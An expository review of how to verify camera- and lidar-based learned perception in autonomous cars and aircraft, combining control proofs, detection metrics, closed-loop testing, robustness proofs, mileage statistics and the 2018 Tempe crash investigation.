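# Verifying Learned Perception by Joining Cyber-Physical Systems Engineering, Computer Vision, Machine Learning and Software Testing

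## What has to be verified when a machine relies on learned perception?

Cars, aircraft and robots increasingly steer and brake using estimates that a neural network computes from camera images or from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. Engineers train it by adjusting the parameters until it gives good results on a large body of examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. A machine's perception module is the software that turns sensor data into an estimate of the world, usually with such a network. Verifying learned perception means finding out whether a machine that depends on such a module is safe, and producing evidence that other people can check.

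*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automatic emergency braking as its running example. The system monitors the road through learned perception, assesses the situation and brakes without the driver's input when a collision is close. Traditional safety engineering could count on a human to take over when the automation failed. That is not possible here, because the system has to act faster than any driver can react. Braking at the wrong moment can also cause severe harm, so the system cannot just brake whenever its perception is uncertain.

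### One round of the loop

A sensor, such as a camera behind the windscreen, captures an image of the scene. From this image, the perception module computes an estimate, for instance that an obstacle stands 30 m ahead. The controller, usually conventional software, turns the estimate into a command for the brakes, throttle or steering. The car moves in response, and its movement changes the next image. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, represent it with four components (sensor, perception, controller, dynamics) and note that the adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping systems already on the road have a similar structure.

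Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, compress the cycle into one line:

next state = f(x, g(h(x, e)))

It reads from the inside out.

- x is the state, the few physical quantities that describe the machine and its surroundings for the purpose of control. For emergency braking these are mainly the distance to the obstacle and the speed of the car.
- e stands for the environment conditions: light, weather, scenery and whatever else changes the image without changing the state. Fog does not move the obstacle.
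- h covers everything between the world and the estimate, so the sensor and the perception module together. It takes the true state and the conditions and returns an estimate.
- g is the controller. It takes the estimate and returns a command.
- f is the dynamics, the physics of the machine. It takes the true state and the command and returns the state one time step later.

Most of the difficulty comes from x appearing twice on the right-hand side. The physics depends on the true state, but the controller has only the estimate. If a car is 22 m from an obstacle and its perception module returns 35 m, the car drives on as though it had 35 m.

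Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, split h into a sensor that produces an observation and an estimator that processes it, and they let e vary randomly from one time step to the next. Miao, Darir and Mitra hold e fixed for a whole run. A fixed e can suit fog, which lasts for an entire approach, while a varying e can suit glare off a wet road, which may come and go between two images.

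With the loop in this form, one can define safety without mentioning images. The designer marks some states as unsafe. For a car that must keep its lane, Miao and colleagues mark every state in which the car is at least half the lane width from the lane centre. The system is safe for a given set of starting states and a given set of environment conditions if no run from any of those states under any of those conditions enters an unsafe state.

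### A car that has to stop

The discussion from here on uses one braking example with fixed numbers. A car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take hold 0.25 s after a brake command, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². Its camera delivers 20 frames (images) per second. The controller gives the brake command as soon as the estimated distance is 30 m or less and, for simplicity, keeps braking until the car stops.

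| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the delay | 15 × 0.25 | 3.75 m |
| Braking distance | 15² / (2 × 6) | 18.75 m |
| Total needed to stop | 3.75 + 18.75 | 22.5 m |
| Distance covered per frame | 15 / 20 | 0.75 m |
| Margin when braking starts at 30 m | 30 − 22.5 | 7.5 m, or 10 frames |

In the notation above, x holds the distance and the speed, and one time step is one frame, 0.05 s. At each step, f reduces the distance by 0.75 m while the car rolls unbraked, and reduces the speed by 0.3 m/s under full braking. Strictly, x also needs the time since the brake command, because a car whose brakes are about to take hold can have the same distance and speed as a car that has received no command, but the two will move differently afterwards. The unsafe states are those in which the distance has reached zero and the car is still moving.

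With perfect perception the car brakes at 30 m and comes to rest 7.5 m short of the obstacle.

### An accurate network and a car that stops

Suppose a developer tests the perception module on 1,100 frames, each with an obstacle in it, and the module fails to report the obstacle in 11 of them, which count as misses. The module has found the obstacle in 99 per cent of frames, and most people would call it accurate.

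Whether the car stops depends on where such misses fall. Suppose the camera records a frame every 0.75 m from 30 m down to 22.5 m, which makes eleven frames. One miss at 30 m only reduces the car's margin by 0.75 m, and ten in a row from there use it up exactly. If the module misses all eleven, the brake command comes at 21.75 m, the brakes take hold at 18 m, and the car reaches the obstacle at 3 m/s. Eleven misses spread over eleven approaches, one in each, would not cause a collision. Consecutive misses are plausible because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene in nearly the same light, so whatever hides the obstacle in one frame is likely to hide it in the next.

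A car can also be safe when its perception module scores badly. A module that misses every second frame has a detection rate of 50 per cent, yet it triggers the brakes no later than 29.25 m.

Errors in the estimated distance behave similarly. Suppose one module always overestimates the distance by 8 m and another always underestimates it by 8 m. With the overestimate, the car brakes at 21.75 m and hits the obstacle at 3 m/s. With the underestimate, it brakes at 37.5 m and stops 15 m short, which is harmless to the obstacle but possibly not to a driver following close behind. A score that averages the size of the errors rates both modules the same, even though only the first makes the car hit the obstacle.

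Regulators also set their requirements for the whole car. The US standard on emergency braking, FMVSS 127, requires cars to avoid a collision with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. At 62 mph, about 27.7 m/s, the brakes in the example need roughly 71 m to stop the car, so a controller that waits until 30 m would crash even with flawless perception. Carmakers' lobbyists call the 62 mph requirement unrealistic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, found in preliminary tests of 2025 models that current systems struggle at high speed and in low light. In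 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Whole-car tests measure what matters, but a failed test does not by itself show whether the camera, the network, the controller or the brakes fell short.

### Taxiing, landing and the conditions of use

Two aircraft tasks, taxiing and landing, recur in the research. In taxiing, a camera on the aircraft films the taxiway, a network estimates the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline, and a controller steers. In landing, the network either estimates the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway or controls the approach itself, as in *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), a framework for verifying such landings.

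The taxiing case shows how much e can matter. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) studies TaxiNet, a perception network from Boeing. The same network estimated the heading correctly 91.25 per cent of the time on a set of bright images and 53.87 per cent of the time on a set of dark ones. An accuracy figure therefore describes a network on a particular set of images, and a figure that pools bright and dark images may not match the network's accuracy in any light the aircraft actually taxis in.

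A safety claim therefore has to name its conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer declares the system is meant to operate. The first global regulation for driverless systems uses this idea. A UN vehicle-standards forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the equation, the domain fixes which values of e and which starting states the claim covers. If a manufacturer excludes fog, a collision in fog does not contradict the claim, but it can still happen unless something keeps the car from continuing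 into fog.

Researchers can also calculate a domain. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts from a broad set of conditions and narrows it until the system provably works in the conditions that remain. The procedure relies on perception contracts, which bound what the perception module may return for each true state. For automated landing, it has produced ranges of ambient light and sun angle.

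### Verification and validation

In NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification proves that a product complies with each of its requirements, and validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in the intended environment.

In the braking example, a verifier uses the equation, with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.25 s, to prove the requirement that the car never reaches the obstacle while moving. A validator measures the brakes. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 28.1 m for braking and 3.75 m for the delay. The total of 31.9 m exceeds its initial 30 m distance from the obstacle, so the car crashes even though the proof is correct. The requirement also needs validating, since some obstacles on roads move.

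*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from space engineering in which a service vehicle with a camera and a robotic arm has to find a good grasping point on a piece of debris and pull the debris in. Its engineers worked from 20 requirements and ran experiments in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware.

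Learned perception makes validation harder because h has no design documents from which researchers could derive its errors. They have to estimate its behaviour from recorded images, and the estimate is only as good as the match between those images and the ones the machine will process. Peper and colleagues observe that verification methods for vision-based systems tend to assume this match without measuring it.

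### Four fields and their evidence

Cyber-physical systems engineering studies machines in which software controls a physical process. Engineers in this field most value proofs about a system's states over time. For the braking car, an engineer would first define the set of states from which immediate braking still stops the car in time. At speed v, these are the states with a distance of at least v²/12 + 0.25v. The engineer would then prove that the controller never lets the car leave that set. Such a proof covers infinitely many runs. Miao and colleagues remark that, apart from the learned estimator, a vision-based car is a classical system of this kind, for which many tools exist. But these tools need either a perfect estimator or one with known error bounds.

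Engineers take the estimate as given, while computer vision researchers study how to get one from an image. They study image formation, which is how a scene's geometry, its lighting and the camera's optics produce pixels, and they build methods that infer the scene from those pixels. They usually evaluate a method by scoring it on images labelled with the correct answers. They may break the score down into a confusion matrix, a table of how often the module returns each class for each true class. Labels are easy to get in simulation, where the computer already holds the true state, and harder to get on a real road, where someone has to measure it with instruments.

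Machine learning studies the trained model itself, regardless of what its inputs depict. Its central question is generalisation, or how a model that has learned from a finite set of examples performs on others. Rueß and Burton point out that a model may not generalise because its training examples may not represent the conditions of use. Training also involves random search, so a network can return wrong results even on examples it was trained with. A related question is robustness, or whether a small change to the input can cause a large change in the output. Researchers measure both on data held back from training, and for robustness they can sometimes prove that a stated claim about a network's outputs holds for a whole range of inputs. Watson and colleagues caution that such proofs generally work only for networks of modest size.

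Finally, software testing tries to find a program's failures before its users encounter them. A tester needs useful inputs and a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the outcome was right. For the braking car as a whole, the oracle only has to check whether the car hit the obstacle, but for a single camera frame it needs the true distance. Testers also consider coverage, which is how much of the possible behaviour their tests have exercised. Car companies collect driving scenarios from fleets of real and simulated vehicles, but Rueß and Burton find it unclear how anyone could determine that the collection is large enough. Mitra and colleagues note that simulation and field trials work on the full-scale system with its actual network and camera, which formal proof rarely does, but that no number of such trials amounts to a guarantee.

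## Why can no single field verify perception on its own?

Each of the four fields can show something useful about the braking car, but none can show by itself that the car stops. The limits of each field's evidence depend on what its methods assume.

### Detection scores

Computer vision researchers compare object detectors mainly by average precision. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a confidence score. An evaluator counts a box as correct if it overlaps a labelled box closely enough. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Accepting less confident boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall.

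A detector's test score shows how well it finds objects in images like those in the test set, but it weights every object equally, regardless of the consequences of missing it. Philion, Kar and Fidler pointed out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) that missing a distant parked car lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car that brakes hard just ahead. Similarly, a detector that always reports a phantom car directly in front gets roughly the same score as one that always reports it 30 m behind.

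They proposed a planner-centric metric, which scores a detector by its effect on the car's plan. They first trained a network to predict where a car will drive over roughly the next four seconds, given a map and a list of surrounding objects. To score a detector on a scene, they run this planner once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's objects. Each run gives a probability for every 0.3 m cell of a grid around the car, at each future moment. The metric adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

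PKL = sum over future moments of D(plan given true objects ‖ plan given detected objects)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical, so a perfect detector scores zero.

To test the metric, Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene and varied which ones. The nuScenes Detection Score, which is widely used and combines average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed, stayed about the same whichever vehicles they deleted. The new metric gave worse scores when the missing vehicles were closer or faster. When the new metric and standard ones gave different results, human judges agreed with the new one 79 per cent of the time.

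But a metric that agrees with human judges may not predict crashes. This metric also measures how much a plan changes, not whether the change is dangerous. In the braking example, the 8 m overestimate and underestimate both alter the plan, but only the overestimate causes a collision.

### Recorded data against the closed loop

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared offline testing, which runs a network on a dataset collected without its involvement, with online testing, which runs it in closed-loop driving. Offline testing missed many safety violations that online testing exposed, but large offline errors always led to severe violations online. On this evidence, offline testing can justify rejecting a network but not accepting it.

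Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, reported that a replication of that earlier work, which concerned a lane-keeping network, found a closer link between offline and online results. Their own study was the first to measure how well detection scores predict driving. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved a version of each halfway through training and at the end. They ran all 16 in the same driving system in CARLA, an open driving simulator, on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. They compared the offline scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's Driving Score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

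| Offline score | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Planner-centric, average displacement | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Planner-centric, final displacement | 0.703 | 0.653 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 would mean none (the table leaves out the signs). The ordinary scores did well, and better than the planner-centric ones, which measured the distance between the two planned paths. The result therefore counts against the general approach more than against Philion and colleagues' particular formula. Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the Driving Score.

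This is probably the best evidence that scores on recorded data are good enough, and computing them took about four minutes, against three days to drive one detector through the routes. However, Schreier and colleagues computed the scores on frames logged during the same simulated drives, so they scored the detectors on situations that the detectors' own errors had led to. A developer with a fixed dataset does not have those frames. Including half-trained detectors may also have strengthened the correlation, because detectors that differ a lot are easier to rank. Schreier and colleagues also caution that they used only one planner.

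In the braking example, suppose a human driver recorded the test data and braked at 30 m. Every later frame comes from a car that is slowing down. A module that misses the obstacle at 30 m would next receive an image from 29.25 m at full speed, which the dataset does not contain. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this mismatch among four reasons why offline and closed-loop results disagree. Offline metrics also tend to penalise valid alternatives to what the human did and to leave out the reactions of other road users, while closed-loop results depend on the controller, the simulator and chance.

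More recent studies mostly test end-to-end models, in which one network goes from sensor data to a planned path or a steering command without a separate perception module. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of one such model in CARLA. Two offline metrics recommended by earlier work had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the Driving Score. Giving more weight to errors in frames where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. The paper estimated uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts of the network switched off. On a small remote-controlled car driving longer outdoor routes, a plain average of the errors predicted the Driving Score better than this weighted metric.

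Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, are more favourable to offline scores. They collected published results for methods tested both offline and in closed loop. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no reliable relation to closed-loop driving (a rank correlation of −0.36 over seven methods), but a composite score that penalises collisions and leaving the road, and rewards progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight methods. They also cite work at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, showing that offline error and closed-loop failures follow a regular curve as developers add data and computing power to one family of models. This relation does not hold across different designs.

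In Wang and colleagues' data on eight methods, the offline collision score had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop Driving Score. The sample is small, and the Driving Score measures more than safety. The method with the best offline collision score came fifth in the closed loop because the simulator penalised its slow driving. *iPad* (2025), which tested 20 saved versions of one driving model, found a negative correlation for collision-related scores. The paper suggests this may be because its offline scoring assumes that other road users do not react, whereas real ones do.

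Even from a correlation near 1, a developer would learn only which of several models drives best, not whether the best one crashes every thousand miles or every hundred million. Researchers who design newer safety-oriented scores seem to accept this. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its metric against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. *EPSM* (2025) weights detection errors by how severe the resulting collision would be, and states that its score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

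### Robustness proofs

Machine learning researchers can prove something about a network that no test score shows. Take a recorded image y and a network N that estimates distance. A typical robustness claim is:

for every image z in which no pixel differs from y by more than ε, N(z) differs from N(y) by at most δ

This covers far more images than anyone could test one by one. But the proof only compares the network's outputs with its output for y, which may be wrong. Suppose y shows the obstacle at 25 m, the network returns 35 m, and δ is 1 m. The proof guarantees that the network returns between 34 and 36 m for every image in the neighbourhood. The controller doesn't brake until the network returns 30 m or less, so the car drives on for all of these images.

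Adding the correct label to the claim fixes this for the labelled images, but not for the images in between. Nightfall changes almost every pixel by more than any small ε, so the proof for a bright image does not cover the same scene in the dark. A network may be far less accurate in the dark, as Boeing's taxiway network was.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that the properties that matter most for driving involve behavior over time. The system should not treat an object as gone because the network briefly fails to report it, and the object's motion should be physically plausible. Network verification methods can handle images with very many pixels, but they treat each image separately. The tools of cyber-physical systems engineering handle time well, but engineers typically use them on models with only 10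 to 15 differential equations.

### Proofs that start from the state

Fulton and colleagues illustrate these tools with a car approaching a stop sign. Let d be the distance to the sign, v the speed, b the braking deceleration, A the maximum acceleration and τ the longest time between two control decisions. The car may accelerate only if

2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aτ² + 2τv)

and otherwise it must brake. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, can confirm that a car obeying this rule never passes the sign. Suppose that instead of accelerating the car just keeps its speed, so that A = 0. With b = 6 m/s² and τ = 0.25 s, the condition becomes d ≥ v²/12 + 0.25v. These are the states from which the car in the braking example can still stop.

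The proof takes d as an input, but on a real road the perception module has to estimate d from images, and the proof sets no limit on the error in that estimate. According to Fulton and colleagues, such proofs also assume that the designer knows how everyone else on the road may act and has an accurate model of the car's physics.

Their own system for linking images to such proofs shows the difficulty even in a simple setting. It played an Atari video game, using stored templates to locate dangerous objects on the screen and blocking any move that a logical rule classified as unsafe. They note that their work does not explain how to ensure that the template matching, or any other vision system, is robust.

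### Tests without an answer key

Software testers do not need a model of the physics or access to a network's parameters. Each collision they find in a simulator is a concrete failure that developers can study. Passing runs are harder to interpret because they cover only the cases that somebody chose.

To test the perception module itself, a tester also needs the right answer for each image. In *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed developers at 10 autonomous driving companies and surveyed 100 more. They identified four needs: finding unexpected driving scenarios, constructing complex ones, speeding up the tests and better tools for labelling data. Metamorphic testing avoids some of the labelling by comparing a network's outputs on related images.

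Test coverage is also hard to measure usefully for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software often measure the share of program statements their tests have run, which reveals untested parts of the program. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph may run nearly all of its code. Researchers have therefore proposed neural coverage, which measures how many of the network's internal units the tests have activated. Lou and colleagues suggest combining it with statement coverage for the control software. But high neural coverage does not mean that the tests included a pedestrian on an unlit road, because internal units do not correspond to road situations in any simple way.

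### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the car's approach from its own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

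| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
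| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the prediction stage handled her changing labels badly. It predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. As a result, it predicted several times that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the system predicted the path of a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the left lane. The design did not provide for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

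According to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, this left the car too little distance to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 m away and travelling at almost 20 m/s. It needed about 42 m to stop, because the system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and had to build up to that gradually. The car still had room, but the system did not predict a collision. By 1.5 seconds before impact, when the system first placed her partly in the car's lane, the distance was down to about 26 m.

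When the system finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. A weakness in perception had therefore led to a controller rule that further delayed the response to a late detection. After the pause, the system was designed to brake as hard as it was allowed to only if this would prevent the collision. It would not, so the system sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

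The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The interaction between the modules is therefore not the official cause, but it is why the operator had to intervene. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly 88 m away and stopped the car in time.

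No field's usual evidence would clearly have exposed the fault. The system would have received credit on a detection score for finding an object more than five seconds ahead. A classification score would have counted the wrong labels, but not the positions that the system discarded each time the label changed. A proof about the braking logic would have taken the predicted path as given. A simulated drive could have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to include a pedestrian crossing mid-block.

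### Enough miles, or a much better network

One could object that none of this matters if the car drives long enough without a serious accident. Driving tests the whole system together, so it can reveal faults between modules that nobody thought of, and it needs no model of the camera or the network.

If serious accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, a developer needs to drive enough miles without a serious accident to bring this probability down to 0.05. That takes n = ln(20)/r miles, or about 3/r.

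| Accident rate to rule out | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars at 60,000 miles a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 18 days |
| 1 per million miles | 3 million | 6 months |
| 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million | 50 years |

The last row is close to the rate of fatal crashes on US roads. If one fatal accident happens during the test, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the collision. If each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, they drove 560,000 miles. That is enough to rule out a fatal accident rate above roughly one per 187,000 miles, which is more than 500 times the rate in the last row.

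Fulton and colleagues call purely statistical certification of self-driving cars intractable. That may be too strong for a large fleet, since 5,000 such cars would cover 300 million miles in a year. Even a small fleet can gather good evidence about minor crashes, which are much more frequent than serious ones. Mileage is probably the most convincing evidence for a system that already drives widely and rarely changes.

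Mileage testing has two weaknesses that a larger fleet only partly fixes. First, even a very large total may include few encounters with a rare condition. If a pedestrian steps out on an unlit road once per million miles, 300 million miles contain about 300 such encounters. Even if the car handles all of them, the same calculation only shows that it fails in fewer than one in 100. Second, the miles are direct evidence only for the software version that drove them. Fulton and colleagues note that under a purely statistical approach even a slight modification requires complete recertification. A developer who wants to carry old miles over to a new version has to argue that the update did not change anything important. Mileage cannot support that argument or justify putting the first cars on the road.

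A much better network would reduce the number of accidents, and the Waymo result suggests that scaling up a model of one design does this fairly predictably. But a better network would not make its failure rate easier to establish. By the same calculation, showing that a module fails in fewer than one in ten million approaches takes about 30 million independent approaches without a failure, and the images in a test set come from far fewer. Combining all the modules into one end-to-end network would remove the kind of interface that failed in Tempe, but it would also remove the intermediate estimate of distance, which control engineers need for their proofs and testers can compare with a measurement.

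## What makes the four fields hard to combine?

Since no field can verify learned perception alone, it makes sense to combine their methods, but the fields differ even in vocabulary. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reviewed progress on combining them and found that machine learning researchers and safety engineers differ in methods, standards and culture. It called for a new engineering discipline that draws on both.

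### The same words with different meanings

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with the Swedish car and truck industry. Robustness came up in most of the discussions. The term has technical definitions, but participants usually took it to mean "something you can trust". To give everyone the same starting point, the organisers worked through a confusion matrix for a camera system that detects animals.

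Other words cause similar trouble. The table gives a typical meaning for each field, though people in every field also borrow from the others.

| Word | Cyber-physical systems engineering | Computer vision | Machine learning | Software testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a model of the system meets its specification | Deciding whether two images show the same person | Proving that a network's outputs stay within limits for a whole set of inputs | Checking that a program meets its requirements, often by running enough tests |
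| Robustness | A guarantee survives disturbances and errors in the model | Accuracy holds up in rain, blur or poor light | A small change to the input changes the output only a little | A component works despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions |
| Coverage | How much of the surroundings the sensors can see | How many kinds of scene a dataset contains | How often a predicted range contains the true value | How much of the code or the requirements the tests exercise |
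| Failure | The machine enters an unsafe state, or a part breaks | The detector misses an object or reports one that is not there | The model does badly on data unlike its training examples | The test oracle judges an outcome wrong |
| Environment | Whatever acts on the machine from outside, such as weather and other drivers | The scene and its lighting | In learning by trial and error, everything outside the learning program, even the car's own brakes | The computers and software on which the tests run |

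If a supplier tells a carmaker that its distance estimator has 99 per cent coverage, a machine learning researcher would take this to mean that the true distance lies within the reported range 99 times out of 100. A tester would take it to mean that the tests ran 99 per cent of the program's statements, and a sensor engineer that the sensors cover 99 per cent of the area ahead of the car. Only the machine learning researcher's reading concerns the size of the errors.

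ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, sets target rates for hardware failures. The Swedish participants asked whether a network's misclassifications could count as such failures, but they could not answer the question. The analogy is doubtful because hardware parts wear out more or less at random, so engineers can give them a failure rate. A trained network normally returns the same wrong answer every time it receives the same image, so its failure rate depends on how often it encounters that kind of image on the road.

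### Requirements about distances, inputs made of pixels

The braking car must never reach the obstacle while still moving. A control engineer can express this requirement in terms of distance and speed, but the network receives an image instead. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is a list of about 6.2 million numbers, none of which represents an obstacle or a distance of 30 m.

*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarises a week of discussions in April 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The participants, who came from research and the car and aviation industries, regarded the link between requirements of this kind and what a network does with pixels as an open problem. To require that the network return 30 m or less whenever an obstacle stands within 30 m, an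 engineer would have to state which lists of pixel values show such an obstacle. Nobody can write that rule, which is why developers train a network instead.

Developers therefore specify the network by examples, and the National Academies committee describes a learned component's training examples as its specification. But each example gives the right answer for only one image, whereas the people who set requirements think about the conditions in which the system must work. The Swedish participants, for instance, wanted the animal detector to avoid both misses and false alarms in dusk, rain and sun glare.

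Conditions such as fog are hard to express as changes to an image. Fog affects each pixel by an amount that depends on the distance to the object in that pixel. The National Academies committee sees promise in training a generative model, a network that produces images, to imitate such changes, and then proving properties for all the images it can produce. The proof would depend on how well the model imitates fog.

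There was little research on these problems when Borg and colleagues surveyed it. They collected 64 papers on verifying and validating machine learning in safety-critical systems and matched the proposed solutions to the problems they addressed. None of the solutions covered how to specify requirements for learned components or how to integrate them with conventional ones.

### Evidence that does not add up to one number

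The developers of a car that brakes automatically might have three findings about it. A control engineer has proved that the car stops in time as long as its perception module detects the obstacle and never overestimates the distance by more than 6 m. A machine learning researcher has found that the module meets this condition in 99 per cent of the frames in a test set. A tester has produced a collision at dusk in a simulator.

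These results do not give the probability of a collision on the road. The proof is conditional and contains no probability. The 99 per cent is a share of frames, not of approaches. The simulated collision shows that a failure is possible, but not how often a real car would encounter those dusk conditions. The results do not contradict each other, since the collision may come from the remaining 1 per cent of frames. To combine them, the developers would need to know how errors cluster and how often each condition occurs, and none of the three results includes either.

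The Dagstuhl participants called a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction, because safety is a property of a whole system. They suggested measuring the learned component's performance and working out how that performance contributes to the system's safety. Differing units are one obstacle to this. The National Academies committee contrasts the 97.0 per cent accuracy of a leading image classifier with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly expect. The classifier's accuracy is measured per image, whereas aviation engineers usually state the one in a billion per flight hour. A camera that delivers 20 images per second produces 72,000 images in an hour, and not every misclassified image endangers anybody.

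Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) advise against merging proofs, statistics, simulations and road data into a single confidence score in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda that followed a seminar in Shonan, Japan. They recommend stating what each piece of evidence depends on and where it stops applying. This is more honest than a single score, but somebody still has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether the car may drive.

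Some companies already combine evidence more loosely, as the Dagstuhl participants had observed. A company drives a number of miles with a safety driver and no crash, then continues without the driver and extrapolates. The participants disagreed about whether removing the driver is responsible while the company is still gathering evidence. They also saw statistical problems, because after a crash the company may argue that the event was too rare to count or that the next software version has fixed the cause. One proposal was to start from the probability that a strong safety case supports and update it with data from monitored cars. That would require a method for adding up confidence across all the claims in a safety case and handling monitored quantities that tend to go wrong together.

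### Assumptions that the next method does not check

Every guarantee about a machine depends on assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the relation roughly as follows:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real machine has the property)

Assumptions link the model and data that engineers used at design time to the real machine and its surroundings. A typical assumption is that there is no distribution shift, meaning that the images the car encounters resemble those its developers used to calibrate it. If an assumption fails, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the car.

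To find out which assumptions researchers make, Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand, looking for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume". They developed categories from this material, and two people coded a sample of 10 to 20 per cent to check consistency. An assumption could receive several labels, so the shares are calculated from the 637 labels.

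| Kind of assumption | Examples | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The equations describe the machine well enough | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Other road users, faults, simulators and other tools | 19.0% |
| Physical | Starting states, limits of the brakes, timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | Sensor noise, reliability of a learned detector | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27 per cent of guarantee labels. Yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees. Assumptions about how neural networks behave were rare throughout, and researchers usually treated a network as just another mathematical function.

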